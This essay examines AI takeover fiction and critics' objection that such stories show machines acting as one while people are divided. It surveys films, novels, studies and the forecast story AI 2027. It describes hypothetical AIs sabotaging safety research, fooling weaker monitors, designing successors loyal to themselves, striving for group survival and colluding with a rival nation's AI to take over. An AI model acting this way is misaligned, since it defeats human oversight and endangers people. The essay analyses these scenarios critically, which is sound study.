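# AI takeover stories in which the machines act as one and people are divided: the criticism and the evidence

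## The unified machine enemy and the objection to it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. Writers have told stories about this for roughly a century, and the best known is probably James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a computer network that runs the defences of the United States. When Skynet becomes aware of itself, its operators try to switch it off. It responds by starting a nuclear war, then uses an army of robots to hunt the survivors. *The Terminator*, a review in the American magazine *Reason*'s special issue on AI, says Skynet has long been synonymous with artificial intelligence for anyone who follows popular culture.

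In this story, the machines act as one. Skynet alone decides on the war, and none of its robots object. A Terminator fights for the humans in the 1991 sequel because the human resistance has reprogrammed it. The humans are divided from the start. Skynet belongs to one side in the Cold War, and in the sequel it exploits the distrust between the two governments by firing missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back. The two countries' missiles then do much of Skynet's killing.

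In these stories, a unified AI actor, meaning a machine side with one will, one plan and no internal dissent, faces people divided by rivalry, mistrust or betrayal. The machines have the cooperation that the people lack. A story can also have united machines without divided people, or the reverse. In the Terminator films, the survivors eventually rally behind a commander named John Connor, while the machines stay united. Critics object mostly to the unity of the machines.

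### Three forms of machine unity

Stories unify their machines in different ways, each based on a different assumption about AI. The simplest is to have only one mind. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes conscious as a single being and takes over. Other stories put many bodies under one command. In the later Terminator films, flying, swimming and walking machines all serve Skynet's plan. In a few stories, rivals build their machines separately and the machines then join up. The American and Soviet defence computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) seize control of the world together. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Soviet and Chinese war computers fuse into a single mad intelligence.

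A story with one mind assumes that no other AI of comparable power exists, or at least that none matters, which depends on how the technology develops and who gets there first. A story with many bodies under one command assumes that the bodies obey, which is easy if they are remotely controlled and much harder if each has its own judgement. The merger plot assumes the most, because machines that enemies built to defeat each other must find that they have more in common with one another than with the people who made them. This is the assumption that critics of unity deny most directly.

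### Other complaints about the same films

People also complain about the Terminator films for reasons unrelated to the machines acting as one, and it is easy to confuse those complaints with the objection to unity.

Critics of AI takeover stories usually object to the machines' malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". A very capable system with the wrong goals would harm people without hating them, as someone building a dam drowns an anthill without hating ants. Other critics object to the idea that the machines need bodies. The philosopher Toby Ord blames the media and Hollywood for the notion that a takeover requires robots, and points out that the most damaging people in history worked by persuading others, not by physical strength. A third objection is to the idea that a harmless computer turns murderous because it has become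 self-aware. The physicist David Deutsch expects artificial general intelligence to be capable of self-awareness, but only because a general intelligence can think about anything, including itself. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, has said more broadly that films like *The Terminator* do not fit what researchers understand about how people build AI systems. The review in Reason is a similar criticism. It objects that the image of murderous metal machines frightens people more than it should, and does not discuss whether the machines would agree with each other.

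A writer could fix all of these faults and still have a unified AI actor. In Nick Bostrom's well-known paperclip maximizer thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world to get the materials. The AI bears nobody any malice and needs no humanoid body, and the argument does not depend on self-awareness, but the AI is still one agent with one plan. So is the superintelligence in Hawking's remark. Conversely, the objection to unity would not apply to a film about a war against spiteful, self-aware, humanoid robots that cannot agree on anything.

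### From film casts to real software

The phrase "one AI" is ambiguous for real systems, because developers train an AI model and then run many copies of it. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands can run at once. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, uses a stricter definition from Bommarito and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent must at least have a goal, some way of perceiving its surroundings and some ability to change them. A fully agentic system also repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting, and adapts to feedback.

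Agents can also multiply. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that start new copies of themselves, give each copy a subtask and recombine the results. A company that runs ten thousand instances of one model therefore has ten thousand AIs or one, depending on whether one counts instances or models. Much of the dispute about machine unity is over which count is relevant.

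Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. When it fails, the system has goals that nobody chose, and every instance of that model may well share them. Bostrom also introduced the term singleton, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a machine (a world government would qualify), and it differs from a unified AI actor in being a state of the world rather than a way for machines to behave in a conflict. If several AIs overthrew human governments together and then divided the planet between them, they would have acted as one for a while without producing a singleton.

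### Who objects

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that people are "othering" AIs, treating them as an alien and threatening group because they are different. He thinks the most likely future has many organisations supplying many AIs under the pressure of law and competition. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog, he links othering to the idea of a unified enemy. He says that people who feel more partial to their own side of an "us-them" line tend to hold more essentialist views of what "they" have in common. This is his impression from a round of conversations about AI risk, and he offers it as the single factor that best explains who worries and who does not.

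The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed Hanson's accusation in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, replied with a comment that makes the sharpest version of the objection to unity. He wrote that AIs will not form a natural coalition, a group whose members side together because they see themselves as one group with common interests. He considers the opposite assumption a case of out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of another group as more alike than members of one's own.

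David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, comes closest to complaining about science fiction. In his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a set of short pieces in Reason by Brin, Hanson and the lawyer Mike Godwin, he lists three clichés that he thinks AI developers take for granted: that AIs will stay under the control of a couple of dozen corporations and states, that they will spread like an invasive species, or that they will merge into a "Skynet-like absolute monarchy". He finds all three in science fiction and in human history, and would prefer AIs that compete and expose each other's faults. He repeated the criticism in January 2026 in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, which attributes some of the clichés to "cheap sci-fi".

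Evans and two colleagues, all on a research team at Google, reject the picture of advanced AI as "a single, titanic mind" and expect something more like a growing city of people and agents. They report that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, work through hard problems by simulating a debate between several perspectives, and that this debate accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. The finding supports the idea that intelligence is internally plural, but it provides little evidence about whether separate AIs would take different sides, since a mind that argues with itself can still act as one, as people do.

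Most of this criticism appears in essays, blog posts and forum comments. Evans and colleagues published their piece in *Science* in March 2026, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) already cites it, but it is also an essay and does not test how rival AIs behave. Hanson and Barnett are mainly criticizing arguments for AI risk, Brin the assumptions of the AI industry, and Evans and colleagues the "singularity", the idea of a machine that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. The objection applies to Hollywood films by extension.

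### The objection as five claims

None of these critics sets the whole case out in order. Assembled from their writings, and at full strength, it comes to this:

1. AIs will be many.
2. They will have different makers and different goals.
3. They will have no reason to side together against people.
4. Coordinating in secret will be hard for them, as it is for people.
5. Stories that hide all this mislead the public.

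Some of the evidence for the first claim is easy to check, since anyone can count the companies that sell AI systems and the models they offer. But current counts can't settle whether one developer will later pull so far ahead that the others stop mattering. Hanson expects the leaders to keep close competitors because most innovation in history has come in small steps. Evans and colleagues write of hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions, but a trillion agents could still run on a handful of models.

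AIs are known to have different makers, and researchers can investigate whether their goals also differ by putting models from several developers into the same situations and comparing what they do. Hanson argues that the organisations that build AIs and the customers that use them roughly choose the values on which the AIs act, and that both have good reason to keep testing, since most of the harm from mistakes falls on them. This argument assumes that alignment works at least tolerably well. If it failed everywhere, the AIs could have different goals, none of which left much room for people.

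The third claim so far rests mostly on analogy. Barnett compares AIs to clever people, who could in principle unite and defeat everybody else but never try, because they do not think of themselves as a group. On the other side, one participant in the discussion under *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* compares AIs to the European colonial powers, which competed fiercely but still found ways to exclude their native allies from the deals they reached. Neither comparison proves much about software. An experiment can test part of the question, for instance by having one model monitor another and recording whether it reports or conceals the other's misbehaviour.

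Secret coordination is the easiest of the five to test, since researchers can give groups of agents a task and watch what they arrange among themselves, and real incidents provide more evidence. The reasoning behind the claim is old and has nothing to do with computers. Barnett notes that each party that learns of a plot might reveal it, and Hanson adds that the first successful grab for power would make the next one easier, possibly at the original plotters' expense. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that human-level AIs in numbers comparable to humanity, and bent on disempowering it, would threaten civilisation even without superintelligence. The post objects that he assumes fluid coordination across that whole population.

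Only studies of audiences can support the fifth claim. It also depends on the other four, because a film cannot mislead people about machine unity if the machines would in fact unite. But the first four claims could all be true even if the films did not change what the public believes about AI.

The first four claims describe obstacles to a united machine side, and some matter more than others. If one system surpasses all the rest, the first claim fails and the next three largely stop applying, except to the question of whether that system's own copies would stay united. If there are many systems, and they share a goal or strike a bargain despite having different ones, they still have to organise without people noticing. A critic who is wrong about both goals and common cause can therefore still argue from the fourth claim that a takeover by united machines is unlikely. Similarly, someone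 who thinks AIs will coordinate far better than people do can answer the critics without assuming that the AIs are alike.

Some critics concede that AIs might act together. Hanson grants that a coalition of many AIs "and their allies" might one day seize human property, after which most people might die by violence or starve. He thinks this is unlikely for the same reasons that such seizures are rare among people. Brin thinks people would have to bring about rivalry between AIs. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he calls for incentives that would make the most powerful AIs into separate individuals, because AIs can't compete unless they are separate. By January 2026 he was writing that AIs can split into independent units whenever they like, and that the difficult part may be keeping the units separate enough to compete in earnest.

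## What takeover stories show about machine unity and human division

A character in the first play about robots, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), proposed something similar to Brin's idea of keeping machines separate enough to compete. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes all the robots, which are artificial workers of living tissue, on one island and ships them around the world as labourers and soldiers. By the second act, robots abroad have revolted, and the managers on the island believe the revolt is over. Harry Domin, who runs the company, plans to prevent another by opening a factory in every country, each making "national" robots with their own colour and language. People will then stir up misunderstandings between them until "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark", which he expects will keep humanity safe.

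Domin never gets to try his plan. Minutes later, a colleague brings him a leaflet from the mail boat, which has brought only bales of them. In the leaflet, an international organisation of robots orders every robot in the world to kill all people, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. The robots then kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder. Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, so the robots face extinction too, until two of them fall in love and Alquist sees in them a new Adam and Eve.

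The first robot play already treats machine unity as something that needs explaining. Domin's plan assumes that the robots can unite because they all come from one factory. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, blames himself, because he secretly gave some robots a more human temperament and believes that they came to resent people. Busman, the business manager, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in every million, so the change can hardly matter. He blames the number of robots instead. The leaflet suggests another explanation, since it is worded as a command and robots are made to obey commands. But none of this quite explains how the revolt crossed borders, given that governments had been buying robots as soldiers for their wars. When Domin asks who started the revolt, nobody can tell him.

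Looking out at a crowd of robots around the house, Gall also regrets that the company made their faces so alike. Out-group homogeneity would make a besieged person see them as alike anyway, but these robots do come off the same production line. English-speaking audiences saw even less variety among the robots than Czech audiences did. The 1923 translation cut a robot called Damon, who believes in sacrifice for the good of the group, and gave some of his lines to Radius, a robot who wants to be master over people.

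The people in the play are badly divided. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but shareholders refuse and governments order more robots for their armies. On the island, Gall alters the robots without telling the managers, and Helena secretly burns the manuscript, the one thing the managers could have traded for their lives.

### Twelve stories compared

The table below compares *R.U.R.* with eleven later works. They include the best-known counterexamples to machine unity, so the proportions in the table don't measure how common each kind of plot is.

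| Work | Machine minds | Machines that split or change sides | Human factions | How the conflict ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | Millions, all from one company | None during the revolt | Governments competing for robot soldiers; managers with secrets | Robots kill all people but one, and nearly die out themselves |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (story, 1967) | Three that become one | None | A world war, then five captives at odds with each other | The machine wins and keeps one captive alive |
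| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | Two that join up | None | Cold War rivals, who cooperate against the machines | The machines rule |
| *The Terminator* and its first sequel (films, 1984 and 1991) | One, with many bodies | Only a robot that people have reprogrammed | Cold War rivals; later a united resistance | The resistance wins in the future; the heroes destroy Skynet's origins in the present |
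| *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* (novels, 1989–1990) | Many, in three main factions | Yes, over what to do with people | An interstellar government and the outsiders it fears | People destroy the network on which the AIs depend |
| *Reign of Steel* (game setting, 1997) | Eighteen rulers and a few outcasts | Yes, mostly after their victory | Scattered resistance groups and two surviving nations | The machines win, then fight each other covertly |
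| *The Matrix* and two sequels (films, 1999–2003) | Many programs | Yes: Agent Smith, exiled programs and the Oracle | A traitor; leaders who disagree about strategy | A truce between people and machines |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (television, 2003–2009) | Many copies of a few models | Yes, a civil war | Civilian against military leaders; a mutiny | People and rebel machines defeat the rest |
| *I, Robot* (film, 2004) | One, with many bodies | One robot with the ability to disobey | A detective whom few people believe | The heroes destroy the central computer |
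| *Robopocalypse* (novel, 2011) | One in command, then many free robots | Yes, once robots escape its control | Separate resistance groups that gradually link up | A free robot destroys the commanding mind |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (film, 2015) | One with many bodies, and a rival | Yes, the rival AI | Quarrelling heroes; two people change sides | The rival AI destroys the last body |
| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (film, 2021) | One, with many bodies | Two damaged robots | A quarrelling family | The family destroys the central AI |

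Only the three oldest works have a machine side that never splits. In the two Terminator films, a machine changes sides only because people have reprogrammed it. The other eight works all contain some real opposition between machines, so complete machine unity is less typical of these stories than the criticism suggests.

### Mergers, central command and defectors

The two merger stories give different reasons for the machines' union. In *Colossus*, the American computer detects its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, soon after its makers switch it on. The two ask for a connection, work out a shared language and fire missiles when their governments cut the link. Both were built to prevent war, so their shared goal explains the union without any sense of kinship as machines. Ellison's story gives less of a reason. Its war computers wake up, link and use the strategies they had for fighting each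 other against everybody. The resulting mind, AM, hates people in general. That hatred explains why it kills them, but not why the three computers joined without first trying to beat one another.

Machine unity is easier to justify when one AI controls the other machines, because it doesn't have to persuade them of anything. VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, controls its maker's newest robots over a network and concludes from its instructions to protect people that it must rule them. In Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse*, an AI called Archos spreads a virus through the world's automated machines and turns them on people all at once. PAL, in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, is a phone assistant that takes over a line of household robots after its inventor replaces it with them.

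Most of the defectors in these stories are machines that someone or some accident has made different. The robot Sonny can help destroy VIKI because its designer gave it the ability to disobey. Two robots join the Mitchells after being damaged. Vision, who destroys Ultron's last body, is partly made from J.A.R.V.I.S., an AI assistant that had already been working to keep Ultron away from the world's nuclear missiles. In all three films the machines are normally united, and each exception joins the human side. Critics such as Barnett instead expect machines to oppose each other because their own interests differ.

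The machines in *Robopocalypse* are united only as long as Archos controls them. When an android breaks free and passes its freedom on, many of the robots it wakes make their own choices, and some fight beside people. Skynet seems to see the same danger. In a scene restored to the extended version of *Terminator 2* (1991), the reprogrammed Terminator says Skynet limits how much its machines can learn when it sends them out alone, because it does not want them thinking too much.

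### Machines that fight each other

In four of the works, the machines have politics of their own. The Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* are former servants of humanity, and the later ones look human and exist as many copies of a few models. Copies of a model normally vote together. In the fourth season, they vote on whether to cut back the intelligence of their living fighter craft, which have refused to attack the human fleet. One copy breaks with her model, and her vote carries the proposal. The losing side then removes the devices that keep the Cylons' metal soldiers obedient, and civil war follows. The rebels lose ground and have to ally with the humans they had been hunting. The series thus shows copies of one mind coming to disagree as their experiences differ, which is much closer to the question about instances of a single AI model than anything in the Terminator films.

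In the *Matrix* sequels, programs that refuse deletion live as exiles inside the simulation where the machines keep humanity, and a program called the Oracle helps the human rebels. Agent Smith, who once policed the simulation, returns after his apparent death with no master and starts copying himself over people and programs. By the end he threatens the machines as well, so their leader accepts an offer from Neo, the human hero, to stop Smith in return for peace. Machine division helps to save people here, as it does in *Battlestar Galactica*. But Smith is the most unified actor in the trilogy, since everyone he takes over becomes a copy of him.

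Rivalry between machines helps people much less in *Reign of Steel* (1997), David Pulver's setting for the role-playing game *GURPS*, because the AIs cooperate until they have won. An AI in Manila wakes in 2031, decides that humanity will destroy itself and take the AI with it, and awakens about a dozen others around the world. Together they release plagues, offer cures for some of them to obtain more resources, and then go to war. About 40 million people are left when the war ends in 2037. By then the AIs disagree about whether to exterminate people or enslave them. They avoid a second war by dividing the world into eighteen zones, each ruled by one AI, and agreeing on rules for trade and resources.

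The peace is uneasy. The AI in Mexico City wants to destroy all organic life, while the one in London mostly ignores people who leave it alone. Some of the AIs secretly arm or assist human fighters against a neighbouring AI, and their quarrels slow the extermination. There are 31 million people left by 2047. The story includes the rivalry that critics expect, but it comes too late to prevent the takeover. An AI on an American moonbase did refuse to join at the start, and the others attacked it with nuclear weapons.

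The AIs in Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels, known together as the TechnoCore, disagree from early on. The Stables want to keep humanity, the Volatiles want to be rid of it, and the Ultimates care mainly about building a godlike successor to themselves. For a long time, people still take the Core for a useful ally. Its members also exploit human division by attacking human worlds and letting the Ousters, a branch of humanity living outside the main interstellar government, take the blame. Then Ummon, an AI of the Stable faction, explains the factions and their plans to a human visitor. Meina Gladstone, the head of the interstellar government, learns of this and orders the destruction of the network on which the AIs depend. Rival machines can keep a common secret or harm the same people without sharing a goal, but here the secret gets out because one of them talks, a weakness Barnett sees in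 any plot.

### How divided the people are

People quarrel in all twelve works, but the quarrels affect the plots differently. In *Colossus*, the American and Soviet governments start working together almost as soon as their machines do. They agree to cut the link between the machines and later try to disarm the missiles in secret. They fail despite cooperating, because the machines are watching and have weapons. In *The Terminator*, the survivors rally behind John Connor, and in *Robopocalypse*, scattered fighters find each other and form a larger force. The phrase "united machines against divided people" describes the beginning of these works better than the end.

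Division does more lasting harm in *R.U.R.* and *Battlestar Galactica*. In the series, treason and infiltration help the Cylons to nearly exterminate humanity, and part of the surviving fleet later mutinies over the proposed alliance with the Cylon rebels. The split among the machines therefore divides the humans too, because some people will not work with any machine. The objection to machine unity usually leaves out that divided AIs help people only if people can agree on which of them to trust.

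In *The Matrix*, a rebel called Cypher betrays his crew to the machines in exchange for a comfortable life inside the simulation. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, two siblings switch sides in the other direction, starting as Ultron's allies and leaving him when they learn that he plans to wipe out humanity. Some people side with the machines in both films, so the two sides are not quite people and machines, though a plot summary would describe them that way.

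### What systematic studies have counted

Twelve chosen works can show that a kind of plot exists, but measuring how often writers use it would take a systematic sample. Two studies of AI in fiction come closest. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four pairs of a hope and a matching fear:

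- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity;
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant;
- machines that fulfil one's desires, and people who no longer need each other;
- power over others, and machines that turn against us, which they call "uprising".

Takeover stories belong under "uprising", but none of the eight categories records how many machines rise up or whether they agree, so *Colossus* and the Cylon civil war would both count as uprisings. The 300 works also include non-fiction, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) note in *Scary Robots* that the scheme describes English-language Western narratives. Other researchers have used the scheme to interpret well-known films more closely. In *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, for example, Baker (2024) read *The Terminator* as a story about military AI and machines that escape human control.

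For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers to collect 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these works, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 were novels. Two experts rated the AIs on eleven features, including friendliness, consciousness, ability to learn and resemblance to a person, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

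A cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, then produced four types: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000, 25 "infrastructure" AIs such as Skynet, and 18 simple machines.

One of the features, "crowd", measures how far an AI acts together with others in a group, which is close to machine unity. The simple machines averaged 0.28, the infrastructure AIs 0.16, the buddies 0.11 and the human-like characters 0.01, but only the gap between the simple machines and the human-like characters was statistically significant. The simple machines also scored very low on consciousness (0.08), so the fictional AIs that act in groups tend to have little mind of their own and do not need to agree on anything. Osawa and colleagues also found that acting as a crowd made an AI seem less human without making it seem more intelligent. They suspect that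 people find it hard to imagine one intelligence made up of many simpler ones.

The infrastructure AIs are the type best suited to central command, since nearly all are fully networked. They appear in the sample only from 1970 on, which suggests that writers took the idea from real computers and telecommunications. But their average friendliness was 0.82, about the same as that of the human-like characters, so Skynet's hostility is unusual for its type.

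The study cannot show how often fictional machines unite. If several AIs appeared in a work, the researchers kept only the most distinctive one, so a rivalry between machines would disappear from the data. They also replaced similar AIs with the original version, which would reduce twenty imitations of Skynet to a single entry. This suits a survey of the variety in science fiction, but it removes the repetition that critics complain about. More recently, the University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (2026) described how fictional AIs relate to people, as tools, supporters, companions and sometimes equal partners. How often takeover stories unite their machines therefore remains unmeasured. Measuring it would require sampling such stories without favouring originality and recording every AI in each.

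### Robot revolts as slave revolts

Many readers take robot revolts as stories about slavery, which would give the machines a reason to unite that has little to do with how they think. Osawa and colleagues say that human-like robots such as Čapek's reflect racial discrimination and slave labour. *AI narratives* (2020), an essay collection edited by Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon, includes slavery and dehumanisation among its themes. On this reading, the robots of *R.U.R.* unite because people treat them all the same way. They do the same unpaid work, and the company sends any robot that breaks down in a fit of rage to the stamping mill to be ground up.

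Domin's plan looks like an old precaution of slaveholders. Plato's *Laws* advises owners to keep slaves who do not come from the same country and, as far as possible, do not share a language. This advice presupposes that enslaved people would otherwise unite.

If the reading is right, critics who object that AIs are not a natural coalition must consider that people might turn them into one. Machines from different makers and with different goals could still share an interest in not being switched off or sold. Applying this to real software requires two further assumptions: that the AIs mind how people use them, and that they see other AIs as being in the same position. Čapek supplies the first through Gall's secret alterations to the robots. For the second, he gives the robots an international organisation and its leaflets, with very little explanation.

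Shared oppression did not always hold people together either. In Virginia in 1800, a blacksmith named Gabriel planned a slave uprising, but enslaved men who knew of the plan told a slaveholder, and the authorities hanged Gabriel and many of his followers. Fear, rewards and personal ties can turn members of an oppressed group into informers. A shared grievance gives machines a reason to want the same thing, but they would still have to keep the plan secret.

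In some stories, the machines' coalition breaks up once their masters are gone. In the back story of the animated series *The Transformers* (1984–1987), robots overthrow the aliens who made them, in what the series calls a slave revolt. The aliens had built one line of robots as consumer goods and another as military hardware. After the robots win, the two lines fight each other as the Autobots and the Decepticons. In *Battlestar Galactica*, the human-looking Cylons become masters themselves, using inhibitors to keep the metal soldiers obedient.

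The slavery reading can also make the robots look better than they are. When Helena offers to put Radius in charge of other robots, he says he wants to be master over people, so freedom alone would not satisfy him. In their leaflet, the robots order the death of everyone, including anyone who might have taken their side.

### Why plots favour one enemy

Writers also have dramatic reasons to make machines act as one. A single commanding mind gives the heroes a single target. When VIKI or PAL fails, every robot stops fighting at once, and the film has its climax. If the robots had a dozen independent leaders, the heroes would have to defeat each in turn or negotiate, which would be hard to fit into the last twenty minutes of a film. A vulnerable centre also allows a happy ending when the enemy ought to be unbeatable. In *Transcendence* (2014), people defeat a vastly intelligent uploaded mind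 with a computer virus made from its own source code.

Identical machines also save a writer time. They need no names or motives, and heroes can destroy hundreds of them without troubling the audience. The drama has to come from the people, so they are the ones who quarrel. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, the robot uprising forces a father and daughter who have stopped understanding each other to cooperate. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report cited them. Machine unity is also a storytelling device, whether or not it is a good prediction.

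Length may matter too. The four works with developed machine politics are a television series, a film trilogy, a pair of long novels and a 128-page game book, all with room for machines as characters. In the first Matrix film, the agents act as a team, and only one scene hints at a split: Smith removes his earpiece so that the other agents can't hear him and confesses how much he hates the simulation. The sequels had time to develop that split into a plot. A role-playing game gains even more from rival AIs, because players need different enemies to fight and perhaps one to bargain with. Four works are too few to establish a pattern, but if length does matter, it would explain why machines are most unified in the standard two-hour film.

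Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) described how this selection could affect people's judgement. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction, which contains the scenarios that make good plots. If familiarity makes a scenario seem realistic, people will overestimate how likely it is, an error he called good-story bias. For example, people rarely see a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although he thought this might be much more probable than heroes repelling an army of robots.

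Bostrom proposed the bias as something to suspect in one's own intuitions, and his paper contains no experiment that measures it. The bias also does not clearly favour the critics of machine unity. A film is better if the united machines lose because of one weak point than if they win in an afternoon, before anyone has noticed a conflict, so fiction may lead people to underestimate how decisive machine unity could be. Rivalry between AIs also makes good material, as it did for several years in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

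Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related argument in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he raised the subject of advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that they were treating these stories almost like historical cases. An author invents the events of a story, so they aren't evidence of what would really happen. A story also has to be specific, whereas an honest forecaster would spread probability over many outcomes. People who start from a story tend to adjust too little, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. Someone who starts from Skynet may remove the malice and the metal skeletons but keep the single mind, without ever considering how many minds there would be.

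This applies to critics too. Hollywood's liking for united machines isn't evidence that real AIs would be divided, nor do Domin's national robots show that dividing them this way would work. A forecast written as a story, such as *AI 2027*, has part of the same problem, because it must also follow one course of events, however careful the reasoning behind it.

Stories can still help people work out what would have to be true for a scenario to happen. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the *SFRA Review*, concedes that apocalyptic AI stories may undermine confidence in useful technology. But it argues that fiction also lets the public reason about such scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider those that at first seem far-fetched. The Cylon vote, for example, is worthless as evidence about AI, but it raises the question of whether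 copies of one model would still side with each other after having different experiences, which researchers could test in real systems.

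## Forecasts of AI takeover written as stories

Forecasters who write their predictions as stories also face the question of whether copies of one mind stay on the same side. The best known of these stories is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that surpasses people. In one of its two endings, "race", AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, "slowdown", people keep control. At the time of publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

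AI 2027 was written as a story because that form required specific detail. It argues that the project would have lost much of its value if it had said only that a superintelligent system would find some way to win. It drew on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. Such exercises can show how officials might react, but they reveal little about how copies of an AI would treat one another.

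### How the copies become one actor

Large organisations made of copies of Agent-2, an early OpenBrain model, don't work very well. OpenBrain then trains the next model, Agent-3, on group tasks in which "you and a thousand other copies must work together", and gives higher scores for more impressive joint results. By September 2027, the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which form a corporation within the corporation. OpenBrain's staff have begun to say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean the whole group.

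Kokotajlo and Lifland write the same way from then on, and defend it in a footnote on the grounds that the group is "much more homogenous than any human organization" and has far fewer internal factions. As an example, they say that individual copies don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in ordinary research and resisting it would get in the way. But they say the group as a whole tries to survive and expand, for much the same reasons as companies and bureaucracies do. Survival helps organisations achieve their other goals, and those that don't pursue it tend to lose out to those that do.

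This argument is partly persuasive, because workers who don't fear for their own survival have one less reason to betray the group. But the footnote also gives medium-sized subdivisions of the group a drive for survival and influence, and in human companies that drive produces office politics. The comparison with corporations therefore explains why the collective wants power, but it is also a reason to expect rival departments. No faction in the story ever objects to the takeover, even though the authors estimate that the AIs live through about a century of their own history in six months, which is long enough for new ideologies to form, spread and possibly divide them.

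In "AI 2027", one model is united with the next because Agent-4 designs its successor to serve it. Agent-4's own drives conflict, but it builds Agent-5 with the single purpose of making the world safe for Agent-4. The 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". The story assumes that Agent-4 can solve the alignment problem that OpenBrain could not. "AI 2027" gives two reasons why it might: Agent-4 has vastly more research labour, and it can build copies of itself into the new design.

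Copies of Agent-3 check Agent-4's work, find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and report them to people rather than join the plot. This fits Barnett's view that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs will keep doing so. The monitoring still fails, because Agent-3 is much less intelligent than the system it watches and OpenBrain's leaders persuade themselves to discount the warning.

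In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people break up the collective. OpenBrain locks the shared memory, so half a million copies of Agent-4 have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers also question frozen earlier versions of Agent-4 separately. Even without contact, these versions all give the same simple excuse, that the research is too complicated for people to understand. Under more detailed questioning, the versions contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. *AI 2027* thus treats shared goals as a result of training, but a shared plan as something that also requires communication.

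### The deal between the American and Chinese AIs

In *AI 2027*, China's leading AI company, DeepCent, has a misaligned AI of its own, DeepCent-2. In early 2028, it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. *AI 2027* says the two "aren't trivially allies", since their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI then warns its own country's generals about the other country's weapons, and the resulting arms race gives both AIs factories and robots. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve America and China, but it serves the two AIs. The plot repeats the merger of the machines in *Colossus*, but adds an enforceable agreement between them.

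The contract works by replacing the old AIs in stages, under inspection. A side that backed out when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of the other side's infrastructure. Cheating would be so risky that neither side would need to trust the other. The authors say that nobody could do this today, because it requires knowing how to give a superintelligence a chosen set of goals.

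But this mechanism covers only the end of the story. For about a year before that, the two AIs are arming rival militaries, and each must rely on the other not to attack or expose the plot. The story doesn't describe how the AIs communicate during this time or what keeps them honest. It does say that they "didn't want to have to fight each other". That is a good reason to want a bargain, but human governments often have the same reason and go to war anyway.

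Kokotajlo and Lifland also show little interest in what the Chinese AI wants. In a note on the world after the takeover, they say that its goals may be somewhat different, but that "we didn't go into details because it didn't seem important". They may be right that the difference is unimportant to whether humanity survives, but it matters a great deal to whether rival AIs would join up.

### How the people split

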